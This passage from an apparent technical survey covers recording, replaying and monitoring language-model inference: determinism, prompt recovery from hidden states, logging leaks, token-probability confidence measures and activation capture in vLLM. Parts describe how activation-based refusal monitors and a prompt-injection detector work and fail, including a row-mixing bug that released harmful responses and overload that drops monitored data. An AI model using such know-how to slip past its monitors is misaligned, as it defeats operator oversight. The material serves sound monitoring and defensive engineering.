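Even these modes do not guarantee an exact match on a different machine. Large models run on several GPUs that share each layer's arithmetic, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that changing the number of GPUs can also change the output, even with kernels designed to give the same results at any batch size. The type of GPU matters too. An operator who wants exact replays should also record the number and type of GPUs.

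#### Experts that change places

Rounding matters more in a mixture-of-experts model, because the router sends each token to the experts (sub-networks) with the highest scores. Suppose the last available slot goes to an expert with a score of 1.0001, and the next expert has 1.0000. A rounding error of 0.0002 can swap them, so that a different expert processes the token.

When Ma and colleagues compared SGLang with Megatron on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence was 0.0015, more than twice that of the dense model. The two programs use different kernels, so an operator who replays on the original engine should see fewer of these swaps, but Ma and colleagues did not measure how many.

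The remedy is to record which experts the server used and make the replay use the same ones. When Ma and colleagues did this, the divergence fell to 0.00075, close to the dense model's, and tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the two programs became about ten times rarer.

Recording which experts are used for each token takes much more space than recording the tokens. *T1 (2026)*, which describes training an agent for command-line work, calculates 1,536 bytes per token for a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters (48 layers × 8 experts × 4 bytes). At 10,000 tokens a second, that comes to 1.3 TB a day. The model has 256 experts per layer, so one byte per choice would be enough, cutting the daily total to about 330 GB.

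An operator who wants to know why one token in a disputed answer had the probability it did should store the expert choices. They are probably unnecessary for a general impression of what the model was processing. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, makes expert recording optional and does not use it in the main demonstration.

#### Quantised weights

Quantisation doesn't prevent replay if the operator kept the quantised file. Serving a 4-bit version and replaying with the original 16-bit weights is a mistake, because it amounts to running a different model. *Miles v0.1* warns that when two systems quantise the same weights differently, the discrepancy grows from layer to layer.

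Some formats also quantise the activations while the model runs. The engine divides a group of numbers by a common scale, then rounds them. If the group includes tokens from several users, one user's large values can change the rounding of another's. Miles avoids this in its 4-bit format by giving every token its own scale. The record should therefore name the format of the activations and the key-value cache as well as the weights.

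#### Checking a replay

An operator can check a replay by storing each chosen token's logprob during the original generation and comparing it with the replayed value. At four bytes each, the logprobs take no more space than the token numbers. If the server recorded −0.41 for "Danube" and the replay gives −0.42, rounding is a plausible explanation. If the replay gives −3.2, the operator should look for a missing adapter, the wrong weights or a different prompt.

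### When only live capture will do

Replay is enough for most work that can wait. An investigator can replay the conversations of an account that turned out to belong to a fraudster, and a researcher can test a new probe on last year's requests. Stored activations are less flexible because they cover only the layers somebody chose to save.

Replay comes too late to stop a request. If a user asks for help with a weapon and the answer takes 20 seconds, the operator has only those 20 seconds to act, so the server has to read the activations while the model is working. It doesn't have to store them, because a program can compute a score from one layer's hidden state and then discard the vector. The operator can later replay the few requests with high scores to examine every layer.

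Some hardware faults also disappear on replay. If a failing chip corrupts a number in layer 12, a healthy machine will compute the correct number from the same tokens. Only a live capture of the activations can preserve the wrong number, though capturing them can slightly alter the results.

An operator who has promised not to keep conversations cannot replay them. The operator has to compute any score during the live request, before the server deletes the text.

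### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

Hidden states don't offer a way around that promise, because a table of 4,096-number vectors can identify the prompt even though it contains no readable words. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a standard transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) is injective with probability one, meaning that two different prompts never lead to the same hidden state at their last token.

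The proof takes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and looks at the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the weights:

$$d(w) = \lVert r(s; w) - r(s'; w) \rVert^2$$

This function is smooth in a strong enough sense that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Training starts from random weights, and they show that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not move the weights into the thin set.

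The paper that proves the prompt is recoverable in principle also gives an algorithm for recovering it, SIPIT. The algorithm needs the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. To find the first token, it tries candidates from the vocabulary until one produces the stored state. It keeps that token and finds each later one in the same way. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, this takes at most $T \times V$ attempts, and usually far fewer because the algorithm calculates which candidates to try first.

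On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. The proof does not cover weights rounded to four bits, but the algorithm still recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Mistral, it had to try only about 60 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each position. Recovery also works with added noise, as long as the noise moves each state by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

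Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. Their method is much slower than SIPIT, which recovered every prompt in their comparison. But they found that failed recoveries are easy to recognise, because the mismatch with the stored states jumps when the algorithm picks a wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the mismatch is about ten billion times larger than in a correct recovery. A thief could therefore tell which recovered prompts to trust without seeing the originals.

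These experiments used short prompts and small models, and none recovered a prompt from the last hidden state alone. Both methods also require the model's weights, which gives some protection with a closed model but almost none with an open-weight one, because anyone who steals the hidden states can download the weights. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and conclude that they should fall under the same data-protection rules as the text. An operator that deletes a conversation but keeps its hidden states still has the conversation in a recoverable form.

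### Redaction, deletion and the duty to keep logs

Token numbers are no more private than text, because anyone can convert them back with the public tokenizer. They can also prevent a redaction program from removing sensitive details, since a program that searches the logs for "Maria" will not find her name in a list of integers.

Redaction also fails on ordinary text. LangSmith, a service for storing and inspecting traces of language-model applications, has a setting in its software that hides the model's output. In April 2026 a security flaw in the software entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-41182. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41182*, the setting redacted a request's input and output fields but not a third field, which listed events. When an application streamed an answer to the user piece by piece, the software recorded each piece as an event, so the full answer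 reached LangSmith even though the operator had chosen to hide it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41182 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.7.31 of the Python software and 0.5.19 of the JavaScript version. OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026) rates the severity as medium, 5.3 out of 10.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed a similar flaw in July. According to its *CVE-2026-15737* (2026), on every call, AWS's software for building agents wrote raw prompts and complete answers into trace spans, where anyone with read access to the customer's logs could find them. NVD's *CVE-2026-15737 Detail* lists versions 1.4.8 and 1.5.0 as affected. An operator could have found either leak by sending an invented phrase through the application and searching every log and database for it.

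Even successful redaction prevents exact replay. Replacing "Maria" with "[NAME]" changes the tokens, which changes the activations at that position and potentially at every later one. As a compromise, operators can encrypt the exact token record and delete it after a few weeks, while keeping a redacted text for longer.

European data-protection law limits how long operators can keep logged prompts that contain personal data. In *Self-hosted LLM observability*, Churilo (2026) explains that a prompt with a customer's name and a health question is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, and storing it in a log counts as processing it. Running the model and its logs in-house keeps the data from outside monitoring companies, but the operator must still collect only what it needs and delete it when the purpose ends.

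The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some logs to be kept. Article 26 applies to deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work. If the system is high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, they must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including this one, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as machinery. The Act does not require deployers to store activations.

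## Token probabilities as a signal

Token probabilities show whether "Rhine" came a close second when the model wrote "Danube", which a record of the tokens alone does not. The engine already computes these probabilities to choose each token, so collecting them adds much less overhead than collecting activations.

### From logits to entropy

The function that turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$ is called softmax. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 1 to all of them changes nothing. Surprisal is the logprob with the opposite sign, $-\ln p_i$, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability:

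$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely.

Suppose a model's vocabulary consists of four rivers. One user asks which river runs through Vienna, and another asks in which river a little-known barge sank in 1911. The logits are invented, and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Vienna: logit | Probability | Surprisal | Barge: logit | Probability | Surprisal |
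|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 5 | 96.9% | 0.03 | 1 | 42.7% | 0.85 |
| Rhine | 1 | 1.8% | 4.03 | 0.5 | 25.9% | 1.35 |
| Elbe | 0 | 0.7% | 5.03 | 0 | 15.7% | 1.85 |
| Oder | 0 | 0.7% | 5.03 | 0 | 15.7% | 1.85 |

The entropy is 0.17 for Vienna and 1.29 for the barge, out of a maximum of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for four tokens. If the engine draws "Danube" both times, the answers look the same, and only the probabilities show that the second could easily have been another river.

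To score a whole answer, programs usually average the surprisal of its tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities instead would give long answers very low scores even when each token is likely. An answer of 200 tokens at 95% each has a joint probability of 0.004%. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had two equally likely tokens at each step.

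### What engines return

An engine can return the logprob of each chosen token and of the few most probable alternatives. vLLM also returns each token's rank, where 1 is the most probable.

By default, vLLM calculates logprobs from the model's raw output, before temperature and filtering, as an answer in the forum thread *How to get probs directly* explains. The `processed_logprobs` setting, which vLLM added for reinforcement learning, returns the values after both steps. In the barge example, the raw probability of "Danube" is 43%, but the processed probability is 62% if the engine keeps only the top two candidates. Raw values are better for monitoring because they do not change when a user picks a different temperature.

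Storing 20 candidates per token, with four bytes for each token number and four for each logprob, takes 160 bytes. At 10,000 tokens a second, that is 138 GB a day, about 40 times as much as the token numbers alone but only 0.05% of the 255 TB of hidden states from Qwen3-8B. A single consumer graphics card is enough for research. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) used one to log the top 20 candidates for 22 million tokens in 84 minutes. Recording logprobs can slow a server if Python has to track a separate object for every value, so vLLM has a flat format that packs the values into a few long lists.

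Logprobs for the prompt take more computation, because the engine has to compute logits at every position in the prompt, when it normally computes them only at the last. For a prompt of 5,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 750 million logits. The key-value cache doesn't contain logits, so the engine also has to reprocess any part of the prompt that it could otherwise have reused from the cache.

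### Wording, meaning and error

A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why token probabilities are hard to interpret. If the first token has a 50% probability of being "Paris", 30% of being "The" and 20% of being "It", its entropy is 1.03. That is not far below the entropy in the barge example, even though the model is uncertain about the meaning there and only about the wording here.

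Certainty about the meaning does not make an answer right. Whether confidence matches accuracy is a question of calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

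where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers and 60 are correct, the error is 0.30.

Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not help an operator find wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its wrong answers get the same score as its correct ones. AUROC measures how well scores separate the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 50% for guessing.

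### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to separate meaning from wording in *Nature* in 2024. Their method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if a language-inference model judges that each implies the other. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the share of answers in each group serves as its probability:

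$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k} \frac{|C_k|}{K} \ln \frac{|C_k|}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers and $|C_k|$ is the number in group $k$. Ten answers that all name the Danube, in ten different phrasings, have a semantic entropy of zero. If seven name the Danube, two the Rhine and one the Elbe, the semantic entropy is 0.80. This version doesn't use logprobs.

An operator can test a long answer one claim at a time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 resampled answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over the three groups.

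According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the only false answers semantic entropy detects are confabulations, which tend to change from one sample to the next. It also requires more computation, since ten samples take ten times the generation, plus up to 90 comparisons to group the answers. Probes that estimate semantic entropy from a single answer's activations avoid the resampling.

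In a large comparison, plain perplexity usually did better. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors of false or unsupported answers on 17 datasets, with another language model labelling the answers as correct or not. These are the AUROC scores for two of the four main models:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: perplexity | Semantic entropy | Qwen3-14B: perplexity | Semantic entropy |
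|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 76% | 63% | 67% | 59% |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 71% | 51% | 74% | 58% |
| Summaries | 64% | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 51% | 78% | 62% |
| Code | 64% | 67% | 68% | 57% |

Semantic entropy used only five samples per question, which may have hurt its results. Perplexity did best on tool calls, at 83% for the Llama model and 80% for the Qwen model. Its weak results on summaries make sense because a summary can have many good wordings.

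A simpler measure related to semantic entropy is how often the final answers agree. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement with three other confidence measures: the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave to "True" when asked to check its answer, and a product of probabilities over the whole answer. The comparison used 685,000 long answers that open-weight models gave to science and mathematics questions, with ten answers sampled per prompt. Only agreement tracked accuracy well. The product of probabilities shrank towards zero on long texts.

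### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and reason. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the first stage tends to produce good calibration. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning on questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that meaning would improve the model's predictions of its training text, which is what training optimizes for. The argument holds only if the model can predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give. It can usually do this for trivia but not for a mathematics problem that it solves step by step.

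Their results from more than 650 experiments, with 50 answers sampled per question, largely fit this explanation. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size. Many post-trained models were overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration in mathematics. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one trained to imitate good answers were reasonably calibrated, but the one trained further on preferences between answers was clearly less so.

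This seems to conflict with the good results for agreement in Müller and colleagues' tests, which used only post-trained models. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Müller and colleagues report the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if all the confidence values are too low. Nakkiran and colleagues found, for example, that when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was nearly always right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples. An operator can therefore use agreement to rank answers, but 60% agreement does not necessarily mean a 60% chance of being right.

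Token probabilities degrade more. Müller and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and read the probability of the chosen letter. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put almost all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral had the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out. Rescaling cannot repair scores that are nearly all the same, because they no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

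Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, appears to be one cause. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that it mostly sharpens and reorders choices that the base model already gave some probability. In experiments on Qwen3 models, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than imitation did but left the models overconfident. The paper attributes this to the deciding token already having a very high probability in the sampled answers, so training had no well-calibrated examples to reinforce. For example, once the reasoning text has concluded that the barge sank in the Rhine, the model gives "Rhine" a very high probability in the answer, whether or not the conclusion is true.

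Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the same answer is presented as a user's, according to work cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Operators who have a model grade its own answers should therefore present them as someone else's.

### Filtering reasoning by confidence

The probabilities inside the reasoning text may be more informative than those of the final answer. One way to improve accuracy on hard problems is to sample many chains of reasoning and take a majority vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, try to save most of the cost by stopping unpromising chains early. Their method, DeepConf, starts from the $k$ most probable tokens at each position:

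$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j$$

A high $c$ means high confidence, because when one token has most of the probability, the others have very little. In the river example, $c$ computed over all four tokens is 3.5 for Vienna and 1.5 for the barge.

DeepConf averages $c$ over the last 2,048 tokens and gives each chain the lowest average it reaches. It first completes 16 chains and, in its strict version, sets a threshold that only the best 10% would pass. It then stops any new chain whose average falls below the threshold. The surviving chains vote, with more confident ones counting for more, and sampling ends when 95% of the weighted vote agrees or the total reaches 512 chains. Some results on competition mathematics, against a plain vote of 512:

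| Model and test | Plain vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |

Fu and colleagues attribute losses like the last two to problems on which the model is confidently wrong. Some of the savings also come from ending the vote once the chains agree, which an operator can do without logprobs.

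Mallappa's results raise a more serious doubt, because DeepConf's score mostly measured chain length. The test used 500 mathematics problems, with 16 chains each from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Shorter chains are more often correct, and ranking chains by length alone gave an AUROC of 72% on the harder problems, against 59% for DeepConf. On the easier problems the two were about equal, at 64% and 63%. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, DeepConf scored 49% and 52% on the two groups, no better than chance.

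Confidence drifts slowly up and down over a chain, so a longer chain has more opportunities to reach a low point. Mallappa tested this within single chains and found that as a chain on the harder problems grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest average confidence fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the same tokens to destroy the slow drift, the drop was only 0.15. Early stopping brought no benefit either. At half the full compute, sampling fewer chains reached 90.0% on the harder problems, against 88.4% for the best stopping rule. Mallappa does not extend the finding to large models, whose chains are longer and whose problems are harder. An operator who wants to use DeepConf should first check whether it beats sorting by length.

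Training matters as well. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, post-trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three ways. They then compared a plain vote with a vote among the most confident 10% of chains, averaged over four mathematics tests:

| Training method | Plain vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Imitating a larger model's correct solutions | 59.8% | 54.4% |
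| Matching a larger model's token probabilities on its own attempts | 58.5% | 53.5% |

In the last version, wrong chains became more confident than correct ones towards the end. Using only the first 60% of each chain reduced the loss, but the vote still did worse than a plain one. In the version with reinforcement learning, confidence was misleading at the start instead. It ranked problems backwards before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC of 32%, but then separated correct chains from incorrect ones. Taking confidence from only the last 40% of each chain, and keeping the top 5%, raised the result to 63.5%. Li, Du and colleagues chose these intervals on one of the four tests, which may make the results look better than they are. Operators also can't identify the 60% point while a chain is being generated, because its final length isn't known yet.

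### A falsehood, a paraphrase and a phishing email

A model that has learned that the Rhine runs through Vienna may generate this claim in all ten of ten samples, with high logprobs, zero semantic entropy and perfect agreement. Müller and colleagues name such repeated errors as a condition under which agreement fails. More samples don't help, because every score of this kind depends only on the model's own distribution, which favours the error. The operator needs outside evidence, such as a reference work or a different model that doesn't make the same mistake.

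Conversely, a model's correct explanation of why the sky is blue contains many high-surprisal tokens, because the model could start with sunlight, with air molecules or with "Great question". A threshold on token probabilities would wrongly flag the explanation. Grouping samples by meaning avoids this false alarm, and so does requiring a one-word answer where the task allows one.

In a third case, a model complies with a request for a phishing email. The text consists of ordinary business phrases, so its logprobs may look just like those of a genuine reminder from a bank. Even if the probability of the first token were split between a refusal and "Subject:", that would show only that the model's safety training had nearly prevented the answer, not whether the user was a criminal or a company preparing a security course. Perplexity, whether low or high, is not evidence of whether a request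 is harmless or misuse, so the operator has to judge intent and harm from other signals.

### Routing, retries and broken deployments

Token probabilities are more useful for deciding which answers to check. When confidence is low, an operator can send the question to a stronger model, ask a person or decline to answer. Sisodia suggests the same responses when the confidence a model states is low. Before relying on a threshold, the operator should test the model on a few hundred questions with known answers to check that the scores vary and that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. The operator has to repeat this test for each new model, because the damage from post-training differs so much between developers.

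Operators can use perplexity to choose which answers to check by resampling. Sampling ten extra answers for every request would take about eleven times as much generation compute, but doing so only for the 5% of answers with the highest perplexity adds about 50%. If the extra answers agree with the original, the server can return it. If they disagree, the server can send the question to a person. Wrong answers will still get through if they have low perplexity or if the extra answers repeat the same error.

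Operators can use token log-probabilities to detect a broken deployment, whether or not the model's answers are correct. If they keep some answers and their logprobs from a time when the system worked, they can regularly run the same text through the server and compare the new logprobs with the stored ones. A large shift can reveal the wrong weights or careless quantisation. This comparison is more precise than watching speculative-decoding acceptance rates, which also change with the users' questions.

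Changes in probability can be hard to compare, because a fall from 99.9% to 99.7% looks trivial beside one from 90% to 75%. *RATIO* (2026), a paper on quantised reasoning models, uses log-odds instead:

$$\text{shift} = \ln\frac{p_Q}{1-p_Q} - \ln\frac{p_F}{1-p_F}$$

where $p_F$ is the token's probability in the full-precision model and $p_Q$ its probability in the quantised one. Both falls come to about −1.1, the same change in the token's logit if all the other logits stay fixed.

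Live traffic can also reveal a faulty sampler. At a temperature of 1 without filtering, the average surprisal of the sampled tokens should match the average entropy, because entropy is the expected surprisal. In the Vienna example, both should be about 0.17. If a bug like Anthropic's in 2025 removed the most probable token, the engine would draw only the other three rivers, and the average surprisal would rise to about 4.5. The check requires raw logprobs from before the faulty step, since probabilities calculated after it would look normal.

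## Reading activations from a running engine

An engine returns token probabilities on request, but it keeps most activations only until the next step of the calculation has used them. It then reuses their memory, often within a millisecond. An operator who wants activations has to copy them while the model is running.

### What there is to read

Each layer of a standard model has two halves. The first half, attention, computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, which gives attention scores that add up to 1. It then averages the values, weighted by these scores. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own vectors. The second half is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Both halves add their output to the residual stream.

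Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For every token, one layer produces:

| Value | Numbers per token |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 |
| Queries | 4,096 |
| Keys and values | 1,024 each |
| Attention scores | 32 for every token so far |
| MLP output | 4,096 |

At the 16,000th token, each layer computes 512,000 attention scores, 125 times as many numbers as the residual stream holds. The only activations the engine keeps are the keys and values, which it stores in the key-value cache.

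Newer designs change which activations an operator can read. A mixture-of-experts model also has router scores, one for each expert. DeepSeek's recent models cache a compressed vector instead of full keys and values. Some models use linear attention in most layers. Those layers keep a running summary of earlier tokens, so they have no scores for individual pairs of tokens. In a model with several residual streams, the operator has to store all of them or choose which to store.

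*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveys 20 published methods that read or change a model's internal values. Most work on the MLP output, while four need attention scores and two use the router.

### Matching rows to requests

The engine combines the tokens of many requests into one table of numbers, with one row per token. Suppose a pass handles three requests. Request A has a 10-token prompt, and the engine is processing it in chunks. Requests B and C are already decoding, so each adds one token. Rows and positions count from zero:

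| Request | Prompt length | Tokens already processed | Tokens in this pass | Rows | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0–3 | 4–7 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

If request $j$ has $c_j$ tokens already processed and $n_j$ tokens in this pass, its token number $i$ in the pass has

$$\text{row} = n_1 + \dots + n_{j-1} + i, \qquad \text{position} = c_j + i$$

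For request C, the row is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 and the position is 12. Its prompt fills positions 0 to 11, so row 5 holds the first token of its answer.

In the next pass, A's last two prompt tokens take rows 0 and 1. If B has finished, C moves to row 2. The capture program must therefore repeat the calculation for every pass. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that does this for vLLM, using the counts from the engine's scheduler.

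A mistake in this step can give one user's score to another. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, tested such a mistake in a system that uses activations to refuse harmful requests. They stored its running scores by row and stopped clearing them when a new request arrived. Of 1,704 decisions, 904 changed, and the server released 878 responses to harmful prompts that it would otherwise have refused.

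If a prompt begins with text that the engine has cached, the engine skips those tokens and produces no rows for them, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses them. Zhang and colleagues read the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes.

*vLLM-Lens* describes a plug-in whose code is in a UK government repository. When several GPUs share a layer, they all end up with the same residual stream, so the plug-in copies it from only one of them. Other values are split across the GPUs, and Yu and colleagues label each piece with the GPU it came from so that another program can join the pieces later.

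### Recorded graphs that skip Python

Research code usually reads activations with a hook, a Python function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes. Serving engines avoid running Python during decode because each pass consists of hundreds of small GPU operations, and the GPU would often sit idle waiting for the next instruction. Instead, vLLM records the operations at start-up in a CUDA graph, which the GPU can later replay with a single command. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's start-up time, explains that vLLM needs a separate recording for each batch size. A hook runs during the recording, but the replay contains no Python, so the hook captures nothing from real traffic.

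Hooks work again if the operator turns the graphs off, but the server becomes much slower. On Qwen3-4B, Zhang and colleagues' system kept only 35 to 49% of vLLM's normal throughput with a Python hook, compared with at least 96% when it copied activations using a GPU operation built into the graph.

Most of this loss comes from interrupting the GPU, not from moving data. When Yu and colleagues ran a version of their capture system, DMI-Lib, with Python callbacks on Qwen3-1.7B, a decode step took 64% longer, and about 95% of the extra time went on computation. The normal version, which does the copy inside the graph, added 5%. Slow capture can also delay research. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), saving hidden states during decode was the main use of compute, and the runs took weeks to months.

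IBM's vLLM Hook plug-in has switched from one method to the other. When Yu and colleagues tested the older version at one request per second, the median time to first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that the November 2026 version builds its copying into the CUDA graph by default. They call the remaining overhead small but give no figures.

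A copy inside the graph can still fail unnoticed, for example if vLLM loads a graph stored before the operator added the copy. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by having the copy operation also record the current pass number. If that number is out of date, the server treats the request as unchecked and refuses it.

A fixed graph also makes it harder to change what the server reads. In Blum and colleagues' tests, restarting vLLM with a different graph took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, during which the server answered no requests. Their system, ORIGAMI, loads several reading programs in advance and switches their parts of the graph on or off within microseconds. Throughput was 9.7% lower than plain vLLM's with six programs running, and the same with all six off. An operator can therefore keep a reading program that slows the server switched off until it is needed for an investigation.

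### Attention scores that never reach memory

For a 16,000-token prompt, each head of Llama 3.1 8B computes about 128 million attention scores. Storing them for all 1,024 heads would take about 262 GB at two bytes per score, more than three times the memory of an 80 GB GPU. FlashAttention, the standard method, avoids storing them by processing the keys in blocks, adding each block's contribution to the output and discarding the block's scores. Each final score is a share of a total over all the keys, and FlashAttention discards the numbers needed to compute that share before the total is complete.

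ORIGAMI uses a modified version of FlashAttention that keeps only the large scores. Suppose the threshold is 30%, and three keys arrive one after another with weights of 4, 1 and 10:

| Key | Weight | Share when it arrives | Kept for now? | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4/4 = 100% | Yes | 4/15 = 27% |
| Second | 1 | 1/5 = 20% | No | 1/15 = 7% |
| Third | 10 | 10/15 = 67% | Yes | 10/15 = 67% |

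A second step removes the first key, whose final share is below the threshold. Dropping the second key early was safe because the total only grows, so a key's share can only fall. At most three keys can each have over 30%, so the output stays small. The method misses attention that a head spreads thinly over thousands of tokens.

Blum and colleagues measured how much throughput fell on Llama 3.1 8B with 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. It fell by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% when they recomputed the scores separately.

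vLLM Hook saves queries and keys instead, and recomputes the scores for selected heads. One use is to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The detector measures how much of the last token's attention falls on the operator's instructions, and a low share suggests an attack. Ko and colleagues' sample configuration for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B uses 41 heads and only the last token's query. For a 16,000-token prompt, that takes 16,000 scores per head instead of 128 million.

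### The link to the host

Copying data within a GPU is much faster than copying it to the host machine. The memory of an NVIDIA H100 can move more than 3,000 GB a second, but the link to the host carries at most about 64 GB a second in each direction.

Hidden states alone fit easily through this link. For Qwen3-4B, they come to about 1.9 GB a second at 10,000 tokens a second. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, reports that the fuller set of values their system can capture is about 13 times as large. That would be about 25 GB a second at the same token rate, and a server that prefills long prompts several times faster would exceed the link's limit.

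DMI-Lib first copies activations into a ring buffer reserved in GPU memory. A separate thread on the host empties the buffer while the model keeps running. With a 2 GB buffer, an H100 running Qwen3-14B could serve 116 requests at once, compared with 124 without capture.

A buffer absorbs short bursts but not a lasting overload. If the model produces 80 GB a second and the link carries 50, a 2 GB buffer is full after

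$$\frac{2}{80-50} \approx 0.07 \text{ seconds}$$

and an 8 GB buffer after 0.27 seconds. The server then has to slow down the model or discard data.

Yu and colleagues produced such an overload with a test that consisted only of prefill. A small set of hooks added 13 to 32% to the running time. With all 325 hooks switched on, including those for full attention scores, the work took about seven to eight times as long, and larger buffers only delayed the slowdown. Ordinary PyTorch hooks did slightly worse, at nine times as long. (PyTorch is the library in which most open-weight models run.)

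Discarding the data of some requests cut DMI-Lib's overhead from 692% to 56%. One of its settings discards data from the newest requests first, which leaves complete records of those closest to finishing. This works well for debugging, but a misuse monitor could miss a harmful request that arrives at a busy moment. An operator that has the token record can replay the request later.

### vLLM's built-in extraction

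vLLM's own extraction tool reuses parts that its developers built for speculative decoding. Some draft models take the main model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass them on. The tool adds a dummy draft model that drafts nothing and puts the hidden states into its own key-value cache, as Schmitt-Ulms explains. Another component then writes them to disk. vLLM already tracks which cache blocks belong to which request, so the tool doesn't need a separate system for matching rows.

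The first version saved hidden states only for the prompt, and the engine had to wait for each write. vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, lists an `include_output_tokens` option that also saves the answer's hidden states, so an operator can get them without a replay. Background threads now do the writing.

As IBM's *vLLM.hook* notes, the tool takes memory from the key-value cache, which leaves room for fewer requests. Operators also have to turn off chunked prefill, so a very long prompt can delay other users' answers. The tool saves hidden states but not queries, attention scores or router choices.

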